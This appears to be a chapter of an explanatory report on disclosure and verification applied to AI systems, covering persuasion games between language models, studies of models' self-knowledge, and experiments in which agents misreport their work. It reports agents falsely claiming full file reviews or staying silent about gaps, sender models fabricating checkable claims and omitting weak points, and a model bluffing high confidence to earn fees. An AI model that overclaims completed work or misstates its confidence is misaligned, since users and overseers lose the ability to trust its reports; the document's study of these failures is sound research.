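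Still, the gap between the two markets was around 20 points whether or not buyers had already been sellers. Participants swapped roles halfway through each game, and those who had been sellers first bid lower in both markets. They overbid by 15 points rather than 36 when there were four sellers, and bid 6 points too little rather than 17 too much when there was one.

In another version, sellers could secretly pay for five more pieces of evidence, and about a third of them did. Among those who paid, the most common choice was to show exactly ten pieces, the number a fully open seller with no extra evidence would show. Buyers knew that sellers had this option and became somewhat more skeptical. With one seller, they now bid within two points of the true value on average, but with four sellers they still overbid by 19 points.

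Penczynski and colleagues attribute the buyers' lapse to the word "competition" itself, since describing a situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when a safety measure makes them feel protected. They warn that firms could exploit this response by making a market look more competitive.

In the third experiment, by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), two senders know the same facts, and either can lie about them at a cost. Having both report did not lead to better decisions.

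The results probably differ partly because disclosure leaves some receivers with more work than others. In Sheth's experiments, receivers risk error because senders withhold information, so each additional disclosure removes a chance for error. Zhang's buyers still have to correct for selective disclosure unless a seller shows everything, and they corrected less when there were more sellers. When senders can misreport, even a complete report may be inflated. The second sender in Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment also has no new facts to add, and can help only if the receiver can check one report against the other. Apart from the effect of the word "competition", these explanations are conjectures, because the three experiments differ in several ways at once.

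These experiments suggest that users gain most from competition when providers publish complete results on the same test. If each provider chooses which results to publish, users may see more evidence than a monopolist would offer and still overrate the assistant they choose.

### Language models in both roles

The sender's disclosures were true in all of these experiments except the one with costly misreporting. An assistant's description of itself usually mixes claims a user could check with claims she could not. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) designed MixTalk, a game based on such mixtures, and had language models play it against each other.

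The sender privately learns 12 or 24 attributes of a person or thing, each scored from 0 to 4. The receiver can test claims about half of the attributes (hard claims) but has no tool for testing claims about the other half (soft claims). The sender chooses which attributes to mention and what score to claim for each, and adds a short persuasive statement. Each claim carries a penalty, which represents the effort of collecting documents. The receiver then estimates the score of every attribute, including any the sender left out.

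Before deciding, the receiver can check a few of the hard claims. Its budget is two to four checks in the smaller games and three to eight in the larger ones. Each check has a price, and some of the tools are unreliable. Both models are told the budget, the tools, the typical links between attributes and each other's incentives. The sender does best if the receiver's estimate is correct for some attributes and as high as possible for others.

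If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that game and is still charged for its claims. If a sender makes claims about all six checkable attributes in a small game and the receiver checks three at random with reliable tools, one false claim has a 50 percent chance of detection, and two have an 80 percent chance. Overstating an attribute by one point risks the same penalty as overstating it by four, whereas penalties in the costly-lie models grow with the size of the lie. The rule therefore discourages frequent lies more than large ones.

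The same game is framed as three stories. In recruitment, an applicant's assistant writes to a screener who can check a coding test score but not teamwork. In medical insurance, a claimant describes a case to a claims screener, who can check whether the clinical documentation is complete but not how urgently the patient needs treatment. In used-car sales, a buyer can check the service record but not the car's expected reliability. Model rankings varied little across the stories.

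In one sample game, a model writing for a job applicant claimed the top score of 4 for job readiness, which the screener could not check. It also reported a 0 for the completeness of the applicant's work evidence, which a check confirmed. These two attributes tend to rise and fall together in the smaller games, so the confirmed 0 gives an attentive screener reason to doubt the 4.

Five models, all released in 2025, played every pairing 90 times at each game size. These are the average results for the smaller games.

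| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of its checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". In these games, Kimi was the best sender but a poor receiver, while Gemini was a strong receiver but the worst sender. The pattern is clear among four of the five models, but the relationship across both game sizes disappears when GPT-4.1 mini is included. That model, the only one that does not reason at length before answering, did badly in both roles. Five models are too few to establish a general trade-off.

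The last two columns also show that a receiver can do poorly without being easy to fool. A receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus the cost of its checks. All five models were about equally accurate, but Kimi and GPT-4.1 mini did worse because they spent more on checking. The accuracy figures may be too high for heavy checkers, however, because the rules give a receiver full marks for accuracy whenever it catches a lie with a reliable check.

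Mahmud and colleagues partly corrected Grok's excessive checking by including in its instructions how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, and by capping its spending. In the larger games, Grok's checking costs fell by 19 percent and its payoff rose by 6 percent, with no loss of accuracy. In the smaller games, its payoff rose by less than 1 percent. People in Jin and colleagues' experiment had gained nothing from aggregate statistics, but those statistics only described what senders did, whereas Grok received direct guidance on what to check.

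The senders differed much more in style than in earnings. Kimi and Grok made false claims about checkable attributes and exaggerated the uncheckable ones. In the larger games, receivers caught Kimi more often, and Grok overtook it in earnings. Weighted by importance, Gemini left out about half of the attributes in the smaller games and about three quarters in the larger ones, which made receivers more skeptical. GPT-4.1 mini left out just as much as Gemini in the smaller games but made no false claims, and under these rules it still earned nearly nine tenths as much as the best sender.

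### One pair of models under three sets of rules

The tournament cannot show how checking affects a sender, because the receiver could check some claims in every game. Mahmud and colleagues therefore had one pair, Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, play again under two other sets of rules. In the cheap-talk version, the receiver has no tools and claims carry no penalty. In the disclosure version, the receiver automatically sees the true value of every attribute the sender chooses to disclose.

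| Rules | What the receiver can verify | What the sender does | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing | Fabricates and exaggerates far more | Lowest |
| MixTalk | A few hard claims, at a price | Combines true claims, false claims and omissions | In between |
| Disclosure | Everything the sender discloses | Fabricates very little, but leaves out what is unfavorable | Highest |

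Fabrication here means false claims about the attributes that players can check in the ordinary game. It rose sharply when checking became impossible and nearly vanished when checking was automatic, but selective omission replaced it. With better checking, Grok's messages became much more truthful but remained one-sided.

The receiver benefited from this exchange, since its estimates were most accurate under disclosure. When a score is omitted, the receiver can see that it is missing and either assume a typical score or infer it from related ones. When a false claim goes undetected, the receiver relies on a wrong number.

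But by the unraveling argument, a sender should not gain by omitting information in the disclosure version. The rules explain part of the difference. Mahmud and colleagues mention removing the cost of claims only for the cheap-talk version, so under disclosure Grok presumably still saved something by saying less. As with costly proof, that saving alone could explain why a sender would mention only its good scores.

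GPT-5 mini's interpretation of the omissions probably mattered as well. Mahmud and colleagues measure a receiver's pessimism by how far below their usual average it places omitted attributes. In theory, pessimism should be greatest under disclosure, where a sender with good scores could easily have proved them. Under cheap talk, an omission is weak evidence of a bad score, because a sender with bad scores could just as easily have claimed good ones. GPT-5 mini instead became more pessimistic as claims became less credible. It seems to have responded to how untrustworthy the setting was overall rather than inferring what each omission implied. A sender facing such a receiver has an incentive to leave out its weak points, for much the same reason that people in Jin and colleagues' game hid their 2s.

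The tournament results were similar. In the larger games, when the sender omitted an attribute, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini as receivers estimated it at almost exactly its usual average. This was not necessarily a mistake, since claims cost money and the sender preferred an accurate estimate of some attributes, but it is far from the extreme skepticism that unraveling requires.

The comparison between MixTalk and cheap talk is flawed because the cheap-talk version both made claims free and removed verification. Fabrication is a total over all of a sender's claims. Free claims give a sender reason to make more of them, so the total can rise even if each claim is no more likely to be false. A version that made claims free but kept verification would show how much of the increase came from removing verification.

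Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) had people play a similar game in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, where a sender's message has two parts and only one can be verified. According to Zhang, an earlier version of that study found that receivers become less skeptical when they have more control over verification, even when senders reveal the same information. If users of AI assistants react the same way, a company could win trust by inviting them to test whatever they like, even if the tests they choose are uninformative.

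The rerun used only one pair of models, and the tournament results suggest that other pairs would have behaved differently. GPT-4.1 mini told no lies in the ordinary game, so stricter checking could not have reduced its lying, and Gemini already omitted a great deal. Stronger models have come out since, and they may interpret omissions better or choose them more skillfully.

The instructions told each sender to persuade, and to pick whichever claims and values would earn it the most. Grok's false claims therefore show what it does when asked to win under given rules, which may differ from what it would do if a user asked for help.

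Finally, the senders described invented applicants, patients or cars, not themselves. Each sender received an exact list of scores, so any sender that claimed a false score had been given the true one. An assistant asked how good it is at reviewing contracts has no such list and may overstate its ability by mistake.

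## What assistants know about their own abilities

Disclosure theory assumes that senders know their own quality, but a language model can only estimate its own. For example, researchers can ask a model how likely it is to fix a bug, then compare its estimate with what happens when it tries. Rewards can change how confident a model says it is, so researchers can best test its self-knowledge when it has no rival and gains nothing by sounding capable.

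### Calibration and discrimination

An assistant's estimates of its own success can be poor in calibration or discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities of success and actual success rates. A calibrated assistant completes about 70 percent of the tasks on which it gives itself a 70 percent chance. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. In this example, three assistants each attempt the same four tasks, complete the first two and fail the others.

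| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for task 1 (success) | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Estimate for task 2 (success) | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Estimate for task 3 (failure) | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| Estimate for task 4 (failure) | 50% | 85% | 60% |
| Average estimate, when the true rate is 50% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row gives the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success received the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. Researchers call this measure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

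Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help users decide which tasks to delegate. Assistant B overstates its chances by 40 points, yet after seeing a few results, a user will learn that it succeeds when it says 95 and fails when it says 85. Users with a record of past results can correct for poor calibration, just as they can subtract a known amount of inflation. They can't correct for poor discrimination, because the estimates don't contain the information needed to distinguish tasks the assistant can do from those it can't.

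*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) reviews research on how well language models monitor themselves. It describes models' ability to distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones as generally weak to moderate. It also reports that overconfidence is common, though larger models show it mainly on difficult tasks, and that models were underconfident in one study of a coaching task.

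### Predicting success before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) test the theory's assumption most directly in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off extended reasoning because a model that can think first might solve the task before estimating its chances.

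Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no less overconfident and no better at these predictions, except in the Claude family. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to predict better, although most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

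A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model was offered nine work contracts, one at a time, and could see all its earlier contracts and results. It could accept or decline each contract, earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would average 50 cents per contract offered.

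GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It already had some idea of which contracts were risky, and after a few losses it began turning those down, but it did not get better at identifying them. After failing about half the time, every model still predicted a success rate above 50 percent.

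This experiment also gives some evidence that the estimates are sincere, because the models' decisions were roughly what a cautious decision maker would choose given those estimates. A model that loses money by acting on its own estimate has probably made a mistake rather than deliberately overstated its ability. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model gave both an estimate and a decision for each contract and may have kept the two consistent.

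In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chances of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to complete, but their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, so their ability to tell the two apart improved at first and then got worse.

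### What adversarial review changed

The same problem appeared in newer models on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. In an ordinary review it judged whether the finished work was correct, while in an adversarial review it was told to look for bugs before estimating.

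| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after adversarial review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77 percent success rate and achieved 22 percent. Its estimates before starting work averaged 99 percent, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others.

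All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after an ordinary review of the finished work. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. On one task, the agent that saw only the problem estimated a 45 percent chance of success and correctly named the main risk. The agent that saw the finished code estimated 82 percent, but the code failed.

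Adversarial review lowered the average estimates by roughly 12 to 15 points, which still left Gemini's at about 62 percent. It also cost more than twice as much, at 52 cents per task instead of 23. The review helps distinguish failures from successes only if it lowers estimates more for the failures. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on tasks it had completed and 12 on tasks it had failed, so subtracting 12 from every estimate would have had much the same effect. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that the search for bugs found some real ones, although neither difference is statistically significant.

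The adversarial reviewer did find a bug in one change that failed, which was meant to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The adversarial reviewer gave it 25 percent after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

A second opinion from another company's model is of limited use. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

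Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates while the work was under way. The average estimate of Claude's chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, which is below the true success rate. It fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to complete. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, Claude models had become more confident as they worked. The models, tasks and questions all differed between the two experiments. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent give the estimate and told it to consider signs of confusion. If changing the question can change the answer this much, a model may not have a single private estimate that it could either report or conceal.

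### Training a model to know its limits

Developers can reduce this ignorance. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its confidence at each step of a longer task and scored the statement against the final outcome. If the agent states a probability c, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its score is

1 − (c − Y)².

Under this rule, an agent earns its highest average score by reporting its chance of success honestly. An agent with a 30 percent chance of success scores 0.79 on average if it reports 30 percent, but 0.43 if it reports 90 percent.

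Training raised discrimination from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. In two of them, a formula that used only the step number and output length did at least as well, so some of the gain came from the agent's position in the task. After removing the effects of step number and length, Hathidara still measured between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with roughly chance before training. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Developers therefore have some choice over what an assistant knows about itself, as they do over which tests to run.

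### Claims about work already done

An agent that mispredicts its success may have had no way to know better, but an agent describing work it has already done has a record of what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The instructions ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review. Nothing blocks the work, and the files are short enough for every model to handle all of them at once.

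The transcript of each run contains every command the agent gave and all the output it received. Smyth and colleagues looked for lines of text that occur in only one file, and counted a file as read if at least one of those lines appeared in the output. If an agent says it read all 40 files but the transcript contains text from only 31, its claim is false whether it lied, lost track or never checked. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what each report claimed but had no part in counting the files.

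In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs across 12 models, the agent left at least one file unread. It misled the user in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, falsely claiming a full review in 52.8 percent and not mentioning the gap in 27.5 percent. It admitted the gap in the remaining fifth.

A user therefore learns little from a report that admits no gap, although she can believe one that does. Before reading any report, she should expect a 68 percent chance that the agent skipped a file. Excluding the 152 runs that admitted a gap, 622 of the remaining 988 still had one, so a report with no admission lowers that chance only to 63 percent.

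The table's middle columns give percentages of all runs. The last column gives the share of incomplete runs in which the assistant misled the user, either by making a false claim or by saying nothing.

| Model | Software | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Silent about a gap | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading, if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59 |
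| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85 |
| Grok-4.6 | Grok Build | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Codex | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90 |
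| GPT-5.6-sol | Codex | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Codex | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity CLI | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 85 |

The first seven models are the easiest to compare because they ran in the same software. Gemini is the hardest to compare because it refused the three tasks that involved code, so its figures cover only 40 runs on the other two. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage, although it still had the lowest misleading share. Each percentage in the last column is based on 40 to 82 incomplete runs, so the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 could easily be due to chance.

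The ranking also depends on whether silence counts as dishonesty. Grok falsely claimed a full review in only 8 percent of its runs, far less often than any other model, but in 54 percent it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. It is the most honest of the 12 models if only false statements count, but about average for users who assume a review is complete unless told otherwise.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but their users had been told the review was incomplete.

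In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that take on part of the work. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the report misled the user in at least 83 percent of cases for every model. Some of these false claims may have come from the subagents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

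Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. If the people or programs that grade a model during training see only its final report, the model may earn a better grade by claiming the work is complete than by admitting a gap. Alternatively, training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. It would then have learned to say that the work was complete without learning that this should depend on whether it had done the work. Neither explanation requires the model to decide to deceive anyone.

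These rates don't represent agents' work in general. The tasks were made long and spread across many files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

### Guessing and abstaining

Factual questions also test self-knowledge, because a model without the answer can respond "I don't know." Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs one such test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and reports three measures.

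Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, for an accuracy of 60 percent. The first answers 20 of the rest incorrectly and declines 20, while the second declines all 40. The first has what the firm calls a hallucination rate of 50 percent, because it gave wrong answers to half the questions it didn't get right, and the second has a rate of zero. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores declined questions, so the first model scores 40 and the second 60.

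When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the companies that build them, to attempt every question. Under the net score, a guess improves the expected score only if it is more likely than not to be right.

The firm's overall ranking also discourages guessing, though less obviously. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent of the ranking score and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. But the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 percent correctly, each wrong answer changes its hallucination rate two and a half times as much as a right answer changes its accuracy. If that model's hallucination rate is 10 percent, another guess raises its ranking score on average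 only if the chance of being right is above about 59 percent.

Hallucination rates differ widely among the leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked that Google model first on the test, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Its sibling Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2, so it has broad knowledge but still often guesses when it lacks the answer.

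Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version of that leader, answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but a larger share of its answers were wrong. Fable had an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22 percent of all questions incorrectly. Nearly a quarter of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59 percent of questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly, so about 7 percent of its answers were wrong. A low hallucination rate does not prove good self-knowledge by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

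### When ignorance looks like concealment

If an assistant gives no useful answer when asked about its weaknesses, the user cannot tell whether it is hiding them or doesn't know them. This is the problem of uncertain endowment, in which senders with bad news stay silent to look like senders with no news. In that model, senders with no evidence also stay silent, but an overconfident assistant is unaware of its weaknesses and claims abilities it lacks. The user therefore hears the same "yes, I can do that" from an assistant that is right, one that is lying and one that is mistaken.

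A penalty for false claims can deter an assistant from lying, but not from overstating its abilities by mistake. The penalty can still work if it falls on someone who can check the claims, such as the assistant's provider. Gemini 3 Pro could not predict that it would fail nearly four fifths of its tasks, but a trial of 100 tasks was enough to show it. A provider can run such a trial before release, so it has little excuse for its assistant's mistaken claims.

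## An assistant paid each time it is relied on

Suppose that an assistant does know its chances of success, and that a user asks about them before each task. If the assistant earns a fee whenever she gives it the task, it has a reason to claim high confidence every time. Its main reason not to is that she may stop using it after a failure. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) worked out how much that threat restrains the assistant, then put a language model in the assistant's position. They argue that nobody has to build in the profit motive deliberately, because training models on human feedback can already make them flattering and manipulative.

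### The players, the fee and the threshold

In each round the user has one task. She can do it herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the assistant a smaller amount to try. The assistant keeps its fee even if it fails.

Say a finished task is worth 10 to her, her own effort costs 5 and the fee is 2. Doing the task herself leaves her with 5. Delegating to an assistant that succeeds with probability p leaves her with 10p − 2 on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.7. For a reward r, an effort e and a fee c, the threshold is

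p* = 1 − (e − c)/r.

In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues the fee is only 1 in these units, so the threshold is 0.6.

Each task is either easy for the assistant, with an 85 percent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 percent chance. The assistant knows which it is and reports high or low confidence. The user is unsure whether the assistant is honest and how able it is. An honest assistant always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. An able assistant finds 80 percent of tasks easy, while a less able one finds only 20 percent easy.

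She sees how the assistant performs only if she delegates. A low report costs the assistant a fee, but it also hides what would probably have been a failure. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2003 model by Ely and Välimäki in which customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his efforts to look good can end with nobody hiring him. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), an expert's advice is tested only if the client acts on it. The Confidence Game adds uncertainty about both honesty and ability, and a single report can move the two beliefs in opposite directions. For example, an assistant that admits a task is hard may look more honest but less able.

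The game lasts two rounds. The user does whatever is best for her in the current round and carries her beliefs about the assistant into the next.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the last round a strategic assistant has no future business to protect, so it always reports high confidence. The user knows this but may delegate anyway. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is honest rather than strategic, and an even chance that it is able, so that half of all tasks are easy. Out of 100 tasks, honest assistants would report high confidence on 25, all of them easy, and strategic ones on 50, half of them easy. Two thirds of high reports would be for easy tasks, which gives a 62 percent chance of success, just above her threshold.

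If the user thought the chance that an assistant was honest was below 44 percent, she would ignore every report and do the work herself. At a fee of 2, the threshold would be 73 percent. Strategic assistants of average ability get work in the last round only because the user thinks they might be honest.

If the user expects the truth, the assistant can bluff on a hard task even in the first round and earn the fee without risking its next one. She takes a high report to mean that the task is easy, and easy tasks fail 15 percent of the time no matter who attempts them, so a failure looks like bad luck and doesn't change her opinion of the assistant.

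If the assistant truthfully reported that a task was hard, it would lose the fee and look less able, because less able assistants have hard tasks more often. A user who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the assistant was able would lower that to 20 percent after a low report and raise it to 80 percent after a high one.

Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic assistants do not report truthfully in either round of any equilibrium. The proof for the first round does not cover equilibria in which the last round goes needlessly badly for both sides. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a similar result by Ottaviani and Sørensen for experts who care only about appearing competent. If the listener expects a true report, such an expert gains from giving a false one.

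### How far reputation restrains bluffing

Reputation can still affect how often a strategic assistant bluffs. Suppose the assistant reports high confidence on every task, and the user knows that strategic assistants do this. How her trust changes after she delegates depends on how much she trusted the assistant initially.

| Reputation | After a success | After a failure | When the assistant bluffs on every hard task |
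|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | She still trusts it | She still trusts it | Always |
| Fragile | She still trusts it | She stops delegating | If this fee matters more than 0.85 times as much as the next |
| Exposed | She stops delegating | She stops delegating | If this fee matters more than the next |

With the experiment's numbers, the reputation of an assistant of average expected ability is fragile when the user puts the chance that it is honest between 44 and 88 percent, and robust above that. When its reputation is robust, the user is so sure of the assistant that she blames a failure on luck. A strategic assistant can then bluff without risking its next fee, so it no longer has a reason to be honest.

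The exposed case is rarer and arises when the user thinks an assistant is probably honest but unlikely to be able. An honest assistant of low ability would seldom report high confidence, so a high report makes her suspect a bluff. If she starts out 85 percent sure that it is honest and gives it only a 2.5 percent chance of being able, a high report lowers her belief in its honesty to 55 percent. Even if the assistant then succeeds, she does not trust it enough to delegate again.

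Impatience matters because a bluff earns a fee now but risks later ones. An assistant with a fragile reputation that bluffs on a hard task collects this round's fee but has an 85 percent chance of failing and losing the next one, which is the source of the 0.85 in the table. In the exposed case, it loses the next fee whether or not it succeeds.

A patient assistant with a fragile reputation still bluffs on some hard tasks. If it never did, the user would again put failures down to bad luck, and bluffing would not hurt its reputation. In the example, where the user gives the assistant a 50 percent chance of being honest and a 50 percent chance of being capable, the equilibrium is to bluff on about 65 percent of hard tasks. At that rate, a low report leaves her indifferent between delegating and not delegating in the next round. The report counts against the assistant's ability but in favor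 of its honesty, since strategic assistants seldom admit that a task is hard.

Suppose the next fee matters three times as much to the assistant as this one. A bluff is then worth a third of the next fee, plus a 15 percent chance of succeeding and earning that fee, for a total of 0.48 of the next fee. A low report is worth the same if the undecided user delegates 48 percent of the time in the next round. Making the assistant more patient would change that 48 percent but not the 65 percent, because below the threshold patience affects how the user treats the assistant later, not how often it bluffs.

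### When claiming too little can pay

An assistant might also report low confidence on an easy task. Normally this loses it a fee. The assistant can gain from this only if the user treats a low-confidence report as at least as strong a sign of an easy task as a high-confidence one.

Honest assistants make under-reporting difficult to sustain, because they report high confidence on every easy task. Strategic assistants have to outnumber them and report high confidence more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. If a quarter of assistants are honest, that gap must be at least 33 percentage points. If half or more are honest, no equilibrium with under-reporting exists, whatever the fee, the effort or the reward. Where such equilibria exist, strategic assistants report low confidence on every easy task and inflate their confidence on some hard ones, so a user who sees a strategic assistant understate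 its confidence should expect it to overstate it on other tasks.

### A language model told its true odds

Arghal and colleagues ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. They told the model whether its chance of success was 85 or 15 percent, so it could not overstate its chances by mistake. They also told it what the user believed about it and how much each round's fee counted. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down what it expected to earn in each round from either choice. They repeated this 20 times for each kind of task in 100 situations.

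The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, even though it had information that it would probably fail them. It did so at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations. On easy tasks it reported high confidence 98 percent of the time. It called an easy task hard in only 33 cases, too few to test the theory of under-reporting.

The next table gives the percentage of hard tasks on which the model bluffed, with the equilibrium rate in brackets. The weight is the share of the assistant's total payoff that comes from this round's fee. The theory predicts that assistants with fragile reputations bluff every time once the weight passes 46 percent.

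| Reputation | Weight 5% | Weight 25% | Weight 45% | Weight 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 55 (100) | 64 (100) | 58 (100) | 75 (100) |
| Fragile | 57 (57) | 59 (57) | 53 (57) | 69 (100) |
| Too poor for any report to matter | 38 | 50 | 46 | 53 |

The model bluffed more once the weight passed the threshold, but it also did so in the robust situations, where the weight should make no difference, as if one failure could ruin it there too.

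The model's own estimates explain most of this. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68 percent on average. With a robust reputation and a hard task, it expected to earn only 44 percent of the next fee, though that fee was guaranteed. It acted consistently with these estimates, picking the report they favored 95 percent of the time. So the model held back mostly because it misjudged the user, and a model that predicted users better might well bluff more.

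The 56 percent figure depends on the wording of the prompt. Across five versions, the rate ranged from 56 to 86 percent and was lowest when the prompt made the model write out its expected earnings. In a smaller test, Arghal and colleagues told the model that it was less able, and it bluffed 11 percentage points less often.

The instructions matter more for interpreting the result, because the model was told that it was strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its payoff. The experiment shows that a model with accurate knowledge of its chances will misreport them when given that goal, but it cannot show how often an assistant would do so if its provider earned a fee and never mentioned it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides some corroboration from a different setting, in which several agents bid for work.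 It also found systematic inflation when stated confidence determined which agent got the task.

### The same incentive on real questions

In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence, once with no mention of a game and once as the paid assistant. There were 1,088 such pairs of answers, covering 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
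|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The model was already overconfident, as most are, and the game doubled the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from worse answers, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole doubling to strategic reporting. Arghal and colleagues could not find out why the answers got worse. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the prompt, lifted the length limit or removed the instruction to reason.

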